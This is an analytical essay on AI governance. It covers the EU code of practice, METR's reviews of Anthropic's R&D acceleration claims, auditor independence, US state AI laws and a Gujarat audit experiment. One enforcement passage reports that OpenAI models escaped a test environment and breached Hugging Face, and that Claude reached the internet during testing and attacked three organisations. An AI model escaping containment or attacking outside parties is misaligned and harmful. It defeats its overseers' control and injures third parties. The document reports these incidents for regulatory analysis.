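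The final text narrowed the duty to having independent evaluators test the model, and left the wider judgment about its risks to the developer. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

Both exemptions are reasonable in principle, since testing near-identical models again would waste scarce expertise. But the developer itself argues that its model is "similarly safe", partly from benchmark scores. Once most new models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, similar scores are weak evidence that two models are equally dangerous. The second exemption could matter more if evaluators remain scarce, because developers would be exempt from outside testing as a result of the shortage.

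### What signing the code is worth

The European Commission presents the code as a practical compliance tool comparable to harmonised standards, but following it creates no presumption of conformity. A developer can cite the code to show how it complies, but the AI Office can still find that the developer's measures fall short.

Signatories still benefit, because the Commission promised them less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways, according to the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. This is mild credit for joining, but it would become legal deference if officials treated a complete set of documents as proof that a developer had controlled the risk.

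Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter and has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but Article 55 still applies to it.

The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the code. The taskforce can keep companies from interpreting the same commitment differently. It could also allow the AI Office and the companies to settle on a convenient interpretation while the people at risk are largely absent, though no evidence has emerged that they have done so.

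### The first enforcement test

Developers had a year to adjust before the Commission could enforce their duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as time for developers to work with the AI Office on meeting the requirements. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first broad round of information requests in September.

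In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October, the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether any of the victims were in the EU.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson was more cautious, saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). An investigation could lead to a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

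The Act may not cover these incidents. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether it extends to models that escape from a test environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether it does. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

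The code appears to go further than the Act here, because it commits signatories to managing systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. But the Commission can fine companies only for breaching the Act, so a promise that goes beyond the Act may be hard to enforce. In its requests, the Commission asked about what the models had done as well as what the companies had written, which is a reason not to assume that it will defer to the companies.

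### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. On 5 November 2026 it published two documents about Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's progress. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examines what the company had told the public about this in August.

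The speed matters because AI that helps build its own successors could leave people less time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation plausibly explains the increase. Anthropic sets this threshold itself, just as developers set their own tiers under the EU code.

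METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR therefore examined the company's research and claims, but did not carry out the kind of model evaluation that the EU code requires.

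Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. A composite of benchmark scores gave an estimate of 1.9 times in the main analysis and between 1.1 and 2.9 times under other assumptions. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

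The reviewers questioned some of what employees told them. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since an engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

The disagreement with Anthropic was about how it had described the speed-up. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the company exceeded that factor overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would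 have told readers more than "less than two".

Both descriptions fit a figure of 1.97, but only one suggests that the company was still below its threshold. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, though it found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers cannot fully check either side's claims. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

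### Whether reviewers only legitimise

The critic SE Gyges had argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points out that METR has about 35 employees, that some have close social ties to staff at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those staff. METR takes no payment from developers but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a lot of money. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time, although Gyges considers this less serious than METR's lack of independence. On this view, METR's presence mainly makes self-regulation look like supervision.

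Some of what happened afterwards supports Gyges. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making its models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. One METR reviewer had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, although a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. We know most of this because METR disclosed it, which is to its credit but does not give it any more power.

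The public disagreement is harder to reconcile with a purely legitimising role. A reviewer hired only to reassure would be unlikely to publish a calculation that made the developer's wording look evasive. The finding could still have helped Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, because investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up. But crossing the threshold also has consequences under the company's safety policy, so the finding was not simply good publicity.

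METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in a review of the company's February risk report. It accepted that the risk from automated research was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had had to rely on the report alone, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Such a review is useful if it improves the company's argument, even if the conclusion stays the same.

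The terms of these reviews have also improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the written report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing. For the November reviews, METR could at least disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Those findings rested on far more evidence, but readers could see only a small part of it.

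In the week METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The review may have hastened this admission, but Anthropic had its own data and could have reached the same view without it.

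Before these reviews, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can evaluate the evaluators too. Otherwise, a company could hire a friendly evaluator and outsiders would struggle to notice. The November assessment falls well short of that standard, and METR accepted that readers had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

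Developers can legitimately hide evidence from rivals when it contains details of how to speed up AI research, which could help those rivals, but this doesn't justify hiding it from a public authority that can keep it confidential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report and suggests that Congress demand the full version. In the EU, the AI Office can order developers to hand over documents, and METR already gives the Office technical assistance. This help could make officials less dependent on what companies tell them, but it also makes the Office rely on an organisation that needs the companies' cooperation for much of its own work.

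METR's experience counts against the claim that outside reviewers *only* legitimise the companies they review. METR found errors, contradicted Anthropic in public and told readers what they could not see. But it could not force Anthropic to do anything, and its agreement that catastrophic risk was low is also valuable to the company. Legal endogeneity would further require a court or regulator to accept such a review without checking it, and no authority is known to have done that with METR's work.

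### Auditors before standards

Such reviews are about to become more common. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic and other developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes one commitment as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

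The companies are therefore due to have auditors a month before those standards exist. The phrase "auditors or evaluators" also covers two different jobs. An auditor normally compares a company's conduct with a fixed set of requirements, while an evaluator such as METR investigates an open question and has to decide what would count as evidence. Until someone sets those requirements, auditors and the companies that hire them will have to decide between themselves what an audit examines and what counts as failing it.

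Cotra thinks talk of auditing and verification is premature for the risk of losing control over AI. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and companies' claims about it are too imprecise to confirm or refute. An auditor could still check simpler facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether its monitoring was switched on. These facts matter, but readers could easily mistake a clean report about them for a finding that the model is safe.

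Independence also needs a definition. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients. Accenture is large enough not to depend on that income, but it has a commercial interest in clients trusting the product. Research on financial auditors suggests that this kind of side business can make a reviewer less willing to object.

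Illinois has gone further than the accord by making audits compulsory. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the state's law, signed in July 2026, as the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A developer there cannot avoid review by ending a contract, as Anthropic could with METR, but it could still look for a more agreeable auditor.

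The easiest annual audit would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. If the framework requires "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor has to decide what is appropriate or accept the developer's answer. If it sets a numerical threshold, the auditor can check the calculation but may have no mandate to ask whether the threshold is sensible. An auditor who checked the private version of Anthropic's August report this way could have stopped after confirming that 1.97 was below the threshold of 2.

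## US state AI laws that give legal credit for following a framework

A company can have an AI policy, a committee and test reports, and still use a tool that discriminates. American judges took decades to start crediting employers for their equal-opportunity structures. For AI, some states have written into law whether compliance efforts earn legal credit, before judges had much chance to decide. Texas protects companies that discover their own violations, California lets either side use testing as evidence, and Colorado withdrew its credit before any company could use it.

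Suppose a logistics company uses a tool that ranks CVs to hire in Denver, Dallas and Los Angeles. The company has a written AI policy based on a recognised framework, a committee that meets quarterly, and an annual bias audit. The latest audit found that the tool puts forward 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, an impact ratio of 0.6. The committee recorded the result, and the company kept using the tool.

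| State | Applies from | Credit for the company | What earns it | Must the measures have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | No defence to a discrimination claim | – | – |
| Texas | 1 January 2026 | Presumption of reasonable care | Nothing | No |
| Texas | 1 January 2026 | No liability for a violation the company discovers | Feedback, testing, state guidelines, or internal review under a recognised framework | Only in finding the violation |
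| California | 1 October 2025 | Relevance as evidence | Anti-bias testing or similar efforts | Not required, but results and response count |

The best-known framework is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023. It is voluntary. A company that follows it assigns responsibility for AI, works out where a system could do harm, measures the risk and decides how to manage it. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable, so the logistics company could go through every step and still accept a ratio of 0.6.

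### Colorado withdrew its credit

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. It would also have imposed risk-management duties on companies that use such systems (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*) and required annual impact assessments (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

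In return, the 2024 act presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it met the act's requirements. It also offered an affirmative defence, for which the company had to prove that it had found and cured the violation and had otherwise followed the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. The logistics company's defence would probably have failed, because it found the problem but did not fix it.

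Legislators postponed the act until 30 June 2026, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez called the earlier law "pretty aggressive," according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and repeals the old act only from that date, which leaves a gap on paper after 30 June. But Morrison Foerster (2026) told clients that the 2024 act would not take effect, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, called it "never implemented" on 20 November. A lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could still delay the replacement, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) pointed out in May.

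The replacement names no risk framework and requires no risk-management programme. Companies must tell people when a tool will materially influence an important decision about them, such as one about a job or a loan. If the decision goes against the person, the company has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable.

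The act states twice that complying with it is no defence to a breach of other laws. A woman whom the logistics company rejects in Denver could therefore sue under the state's anti-discrimination act, and the company could not escape liability by proving that it had sent every notice on time. She could also ask for a human review, in which the reviewer would have to consider primary evidence and could not simply default to the tool's ranking. The review might correct the decision about her, but it would not help women who never ask for one.

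The act still gives some credit to insurers and, to a lesser extent, software vendors. It deems insurers compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to a separate Colorado statute on algorithms, and it does not add the condition that they obey that statute. The act also voids contract clauses that make one party pay for the other's discrimination, but a vendor that gave customers the required documentation may keep such a clause for uses it never intended.

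Enforcement will probably be light at first. The attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to cure a curable violation, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature provided $46,190 for enforcement, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office brought and how many companies failed to cure violations.

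### A presumption against the company

Companies could still get legal credit for their documents in Colorado through the attorney general's rules, which are due by 1 January 2027. The interim draft of October 2026 presumes that a tool materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the tool's output and the outcome was consistent with that output. The company can rebut this presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. If it succeeds, the act's duties do not apply to that use.

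In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the draft confuses correlation with causation. Crenshaw argues that a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the tool, and the presumption would then penalise the company for having an accurate tool. The objection is fair, but a rejected applicant cannot tell a careful reviewer from one who approves every ranking. The company has the records, so it seems reasonable to ask it for proof.

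Much depends on what proof the attorney general accepts. Consultants could easily sell a form on which reviewers tick "independently reviewed", and if officials accepted the form without looking further, it would become a route out of the law. Records of how often reviewers overruled the tool, and why, would be much harder to produce without doing the work. (This is a prediction from the draft's design, since nobody has yet had to rebut the presumption.)

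### Texas protects self-discovery

Texas has far fewer prohibitions. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) describes a law that punishes only a few intentional harms but gives the state wider powers to investigate. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* bans developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. Only the attorney general can sue.

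The act presumes that every defendant used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", unless the attorney general proves otherwise. A company gets this presumption without adopting a policy or running a test. The presumption's value is unclear, because the ban on discrimination depends on intent and nothing in the chapter expressly requires reasonable care.

A separate provision offers stronger protection. A defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers the violation through feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines or an internal review. The internal review counts only if the company "substantially complies" with a recognised framework, such as the latest version of NIST's *Generative AI Profile*, a 2024 supplement on risks specific to generative AI. The provision therefore does not protect a company that follows NIST but never finds the violation, and a company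 that finds it through testing does not need to follow a framework. Lawyers may still summarise the provision as a defence for following NIST.

Unlike Colorado's repealed defence, the provision does not require the company to fix what it finds. Under a separate Texas procedure, a company that receives a warning from the attorney general can avoid a lawsuit by curing the violation within 60 days, documenting the cure and making any necessary changes to its internal policies. A court might read the two provisions together and expect a company that discovers a violation to act on it, but the wording does not clearly require this.

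The logistics company in Dallas would probably win even without its programme. To prove intent, the attorney general would need more than a ratio of 0.6, perhaps an email from a manager who wanted fewer women. The committee's decision to keep using the tool might count as evidence, although knowing about a gap is different from wanting it. If the attorney general did prove intent, the company could reply that it had discovered the violation through testing, and the audit would then protect it even though it had ignored the bias the audit documented.

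The provision makes more sense when a company discovers that one employee secretly set a tool to reject women. Legislators may have wanted companies to look for such misconduct without fear of what they would find. But they could have achieved this by protecting only companies that stopped the misconduct.

A rejected applicant may also have trouble starting an investigation. The act lets the attorney general demand information in response to complaints made through a website for consumers, but it defines consumers to exclude people acting in an employment context. The applicant could still sue under Title VII, because a state cannot waive federal law.

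### California makes the response count

California's rules apply the state's existing employment discrimination law to automated tools. They received final approval on 30 June 2025, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). They prohibit employers from using a tool that discriminates, subject to any available defence.

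The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) makes anti-bias testing relevant to both the claim and the defence. A court can consider the quality, effectiveness, recency, scope and results of the testing, "the response to the results", or a lack of testing. The rules do not name a framework, presume that a tested tool is lawful, or make testing a complete defence.

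In Los Angeles, the same audit would therefore be a legal risk for the logistics company, because a rejected woman's lawyer could use it to show that the company knew of a large gap and did nothing. If the company had never tested the tool, the lawyer could use the lack of testing against it too. If the company had corrected the ranking within a month and a second test had shown a ratio of 0.9, the audit would help its defence, though the company might still lose.

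The rules also require employers to keep personnel records, including the tool's data, for four years instead of two. The lawyer could therefore ask for the data behind an audit and have an expert repeat the calculation. A vendor that screens applicants on an employer's behalf counts as the employer's agent and is itself an employer under the rules, so it could face the same questions.

In their study of federal courts, Edelman and colleagues distinguished judges who treated a structure as relevant evidence from judges who deferred to it. California's rules require judges only to treat such a structure as relevant. A judge can still give an employer credit for a poor audit, but the opposing lawyer can use the list in the rules to challenge it.

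Advisers have already summarized this paragraph in different ways. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues (2025), writing for the law firm Littler, say that the rules "require anti-bias testing", which they do not. CalChamber's *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1* correctly describes testing as optional but relevant to claims. Data Protection Report writes that testing "can be used as a defense". This is partly right, since a good test can support a defense, but a hurried manager could take it to mean that any test will do. Littler's version could still become true in practice, as the personnel writers' advice on grievance procedures did.

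California legislators also considered a much larger reward. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version of an AI safety bill would have given civil immunity for harms caused by AI that was certified by a private body designated by the state's attorney general. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". The certifier's decision would have mattered more than the harm, as if a court had dismissed the PIP patients' claims because the implants had a certificate.

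Governor Gavin Newsom signed a later version of the bill in 2026. The office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework in which independent organisations assess AI systems and must meet requirements on expertise, methods and independence. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that Connecticut and Virginia have similar laws.

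### What *Mobley v. Workday* has decided

Judges have had little time to interpret any of these provisions, so the logistics company's prospects in all three states depend on the wording of the law. The best-known case on hiring software predates them all. In 2023, Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in a federal court in California, saying that employers using its software had rejected him more than a hundred times.

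In July 2024 the judge allowed much of the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided how much a bias audit or an AI governance programme helps as a defence. Courts usually consider the quality of a vendor's testing later, when they examine the evidence on whether the software discriminated.

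### Rewarding investment or paper

The best argument for legal credit is that testing creates evidence against the company that pays for it. Some New York employers may have withheld their bias audits for this reason. If a company can only lose by testing, its lawyers may advise against it. Legal credit could change that advice, and fewer applicants would then face untested tools.

Companies also want to know in advance what will satisfy the authorities, and a framework named in a statute is easier to plan around than a promise about enforcement priorities. Colorado's attorney general has promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw complains that such a promise does not bind future decisions and gives businesses "nothing concrete to plan against".

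Critics can answer that a framework without a pass mark is a poor test of whether a company deserves protection. Two experts could disagree in good faith about whether a company "substantially complies" with voluntary suggestions, and each side in a dispute would hire an expert who supported its position. The EU's presumption of conformity raises a similar difficulty, but the Commission at least examines each standard before giving it legal effect. Texas's law accepts any nationally or internationally recognised framework but does not specify who has to recognise it.

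Texas and California also give a company different incentives once it has found a problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that an audit costs $20,000 and correcting the tool costs $200,000. In Texas, the audit alone could secure the protection for self-discovery, and correcting the tool might add nothing to that protection. In California, the audit is evidence for the applicant until the company corrects the tool, which turns it into evidence for the company. California's approach offers less certainty, because nobody can promise an employer that its response will be enough, but it gives the employer a reason to spend the $200,000.

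Colorado's new act gives no legal credit for paperwork, but the legislature also removed the duty to manage risk. The logistics company could cancel its annual audit there without breaching the act, and the ratio of 0.6 might then go undiscovered.

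## What the cases share and where they differ

Of the eight cases, only the US employers case includes every step of legal endogeneity, through to judicial deference. In the others, authorities rejected the compliance structure, legislators themselves wrote legal credit for it into the law, or the process has not had time to finish. For the AI Act, the last column of the table also shows whether each entry is based on observed conduct, the law's design or analogy.

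| Case | How vague was the duty? | Who translated it? | Who paid? | Did anyone measure results? | Enforcement | How far did it go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US employers since 1964 | Very vague | Personnel managers, lawyers | Employers | Yes, but judges often looked only at policies | Lawsuits and federal reviews, of varying strength | All the way to judicial deference |
| GDPR and consent banners | Consent defined, design left open | Consent platforms, IAB Europe | Websites | Researchers did, from outside | Slow, with some large fines | Structures spread, but authorities rejected them |
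| New York bias audits | Broad statute, narrow formula | City department, auditors | Employers, vendors | Yes, with no pass mark | Weak | Agency came close to deference, on the audit duty only |
| AI Act standards | Very vague on acceptable risk | CEN and CENELEC | Members, buyers of standards, public grants | Not yet | High-risk duties not yet in force | Presumption written into the Act (design) |
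| Certificates and conformity assessment | Same duties | Providers, notified bodies, auditors | Providers | Not yet for AI | Not yet in force | German ruling on breast implants came close (analogy) |
| AI literacy | Vague, then weakened | Trainers, consultants | Employers | Mostly attendance and quizzes | Possible since August 2026 | Symbolic structures on sale, no known deference (observed) |
| Code of practice and outside reviews | Vague on acceptable risk | Expert chairs, developers, METR | Commission hired help with drafting; METR takes no fees from developers | Partly | Information requests so far | No known deference (observed) |
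| US state AI laws | Varies by state | Legislators, law firms | Companies | California lets results count | Largely untested | Texas grants credit by statute; Colorado withdrew it |

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of ethics work in AI companies, says it is "clear that AI policy is subject to legal endogeneity". That claim is too strong if legal endogeneity requires a court or regulator to adopt the companies' interpretation of the law. The early steps of the process are easy to find in AI policy, but nobody has yet documented that last step under the AI Act.

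### When compliance structures turn hollow

*Let's Talk* (2019), an essay that applies Edelman's theory to financial regulation, takes three causes of symbolic compliance from her book: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries. Intermediaries appear in all eight cases and ambiguous law in nearly all, so neither can explain why the cases ended differently. A clear outcome measure is not enough to prevent symbolic compliance, since a bad result in New York did not oblige anyone to act.

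The cases differ more in how closely judges and regulators examined a company's documents. Judges who deferred to employers checked only whether a policy existed, whereas the Belgian privacy authority examined what the consent banners told users. A company that expects an examination like the Belgian one has a reason to care about what its documents say.

Structures also worked better when someone in the company had the authority and time to use them, as with the American diversity committees and the AI start-up's governance officer. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a research review, warns that compliance may become "symbolic documentation" if companies lack the capacity to act on it. Regulators need capacity too, which New York's consumer department lacked. But only the employment case has decades of records on results, so the evidence on what works comes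 mostly from one country and one area of law.

### Whether it matters who pays the auditor

Companies paid their own auditors or advisers in most of the eight cases. This arrangement, which critics often blame for hollow audits, therefore cannot explain much of the difference between the cases, though it could still make all of them worse.

Evidence from other industries suggests that inspectors and auditors are more lenient when they depend on the client for business. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) reviews studies in which car owners chose lenient emissions inspectors, and financial auditors did poorer work for clients who might buy other services from them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 supplier audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. Auditors also reported fewer when they had visited the factory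 before or had less training, so payment was one influence among several.

The strongest test is a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Plants in the study normally chose and paid their own private auditor. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

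The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the engineers'.

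Near the end, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but the engineers found only 56%. Under the new system, the figures were about 67% and 62%. The gap was therefore about 5 percentage points instead of 29, or roughly 80% smaller. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, which points to a change in their incentives rather than their competence.

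About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The improvement came from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

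Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator applied penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit.

The experiment changed four things at once, so it cannot show what paying auditors from a central fund would achieve alone. If plants could choose their auditor, they could still look for a lenient one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. The results support changing together who chooses, pays and checks the auditor, but they do not show that the source of the fee is the main problem.

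Gujarat adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the state introduced random assignment of auditors and fixed fees in 2015, but in 2019 officials were still reading the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. Without rechecks, an auditor can more easily take the higher fee and still invent the numbers.

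More inspections by the regulator were not an easy substitute. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a parallel experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants, but compliance rose only slightly. They suspect the extra visits were poorly targeted because the plants were chosen at random. An earlier version of the paper reports that these plants were more than twice as likely to receive a citation, so counting inspections and citations would have made the programme look far more successful than it was.

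### What carries over to AI

An engineer can return to a chimney within days and repeat a measurement that has a unit and a legal limit. New York's impact ratio is fairly close to this, because a second auditor could redo the calculation from the same records. But rewarding auditors with an accuracy bonus requires a correct answer to compare their work with, and nobody has one for whether a risk "is judged to be acceptable" under Article 9 of the AI Act. Methods for auditing AI are also unsettled. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, counted more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over half of the documents it covered did not specify the auditor's role.

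Random assignment also requires enough competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the experiment's first year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on specialised safety evaluation of the most capable AI models, and many of them cover a single risk such as deception or biological weapons. Random assignment could easily send a biologist to assess cybersecurity. It would be more practical for audits of hiring software, where auditors' work is more alike.

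Developers of these models also control what evaluators can see, so an evaluator such as METR would still depend on their goodwill even if a central fund paid for its work. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay for audits, but recommends none of these because there is little evidence on how well they work. A regulator copying Gujarat would also need the power to give the assigned auditor access and to penalise a company that did badly in its audit.

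### Explanations that look alike

A folder of unused policies can result from several processes other than legal endogeneity. Lobbying, for example, changes the words of a law before anyone has to comply with it. *Let's Talk* distinguishes this from the influence companies and their advisers have later, when they interpret the enacted law. New York's narrow definition of a hiring tool and the EU's weaker duty on AI literacy come mainly from lobbying and open legislative change. Technical standards fall between lobbying and later interpretation, because committees write them after the law has passed but before its duties apply.

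Companies may also try to escape a duty altogether. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this "avoision", meaning conduct that stays within the letter of the law but defeats its purpose and saves the company money. They cite estimates of up to €400,000 for making some AI systems comply with the Act, which would be a considerable motive. Their taxonomy sorts the possible moves by what the company hopes to escape:

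| What the company tries to escape | Possible moves | Obstacles in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Act | Put a person or simple rule-based software between the AI and its users | The definition of an AI system includes those that only make recommendations |
| Duties covered by an exemption | Present commercial work as research; release a model as "open source" but withhold useful parts | The open-source exemption does not cover high-risk systems |
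| A stricter category | Market a classroom tool as a general-purpose model; keep a model's training below 10²⁵ operations | A model can also count as a systemic risk because of its capabilities |

The moves in Yew and colleagues' taxonomy are mostly hypotheses. They found little documented avoidance of the Act and often relied on older examples, such as a Chrysler car designed to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. They acknowledge that courts may reject some of the moves, and they leave out lobbying and standard-setting.

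Suppose a recruiter approves every ranking a CV tool produces. If the vendor argues that the recruiter's involvement puts the tool outside the Act, it is attempting avoidance. If the vendor accepts that the Act applies and presents the same recruiter as the human oversight that Article 14 requires, the oversight is symbolic. The recruiter does the same thing in both cases, but the remedies differ. Legislators can stop the avoidance by clarifying the definition, whereas symbolic oversight requires an inspector to find out whether the recruiter ever overrules the tool.

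An employer that fully complies with a badly drafted rule may still achieve little. Many of New York's weak audits are examples, because the rule allowed their main gaps.

Under-funded enforcement can look like deference because both leave documents unchallenged. Before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator gave most audit reports only a cursory review because it thought they were unreliable, not because it accepted them as proof. Companies may still treat a regulator's lack of response as approval. In Gujarat, however, the industry unsuccessfully asked a court to abolish the audits, partly on the grounds that the regulator never followed up on them.

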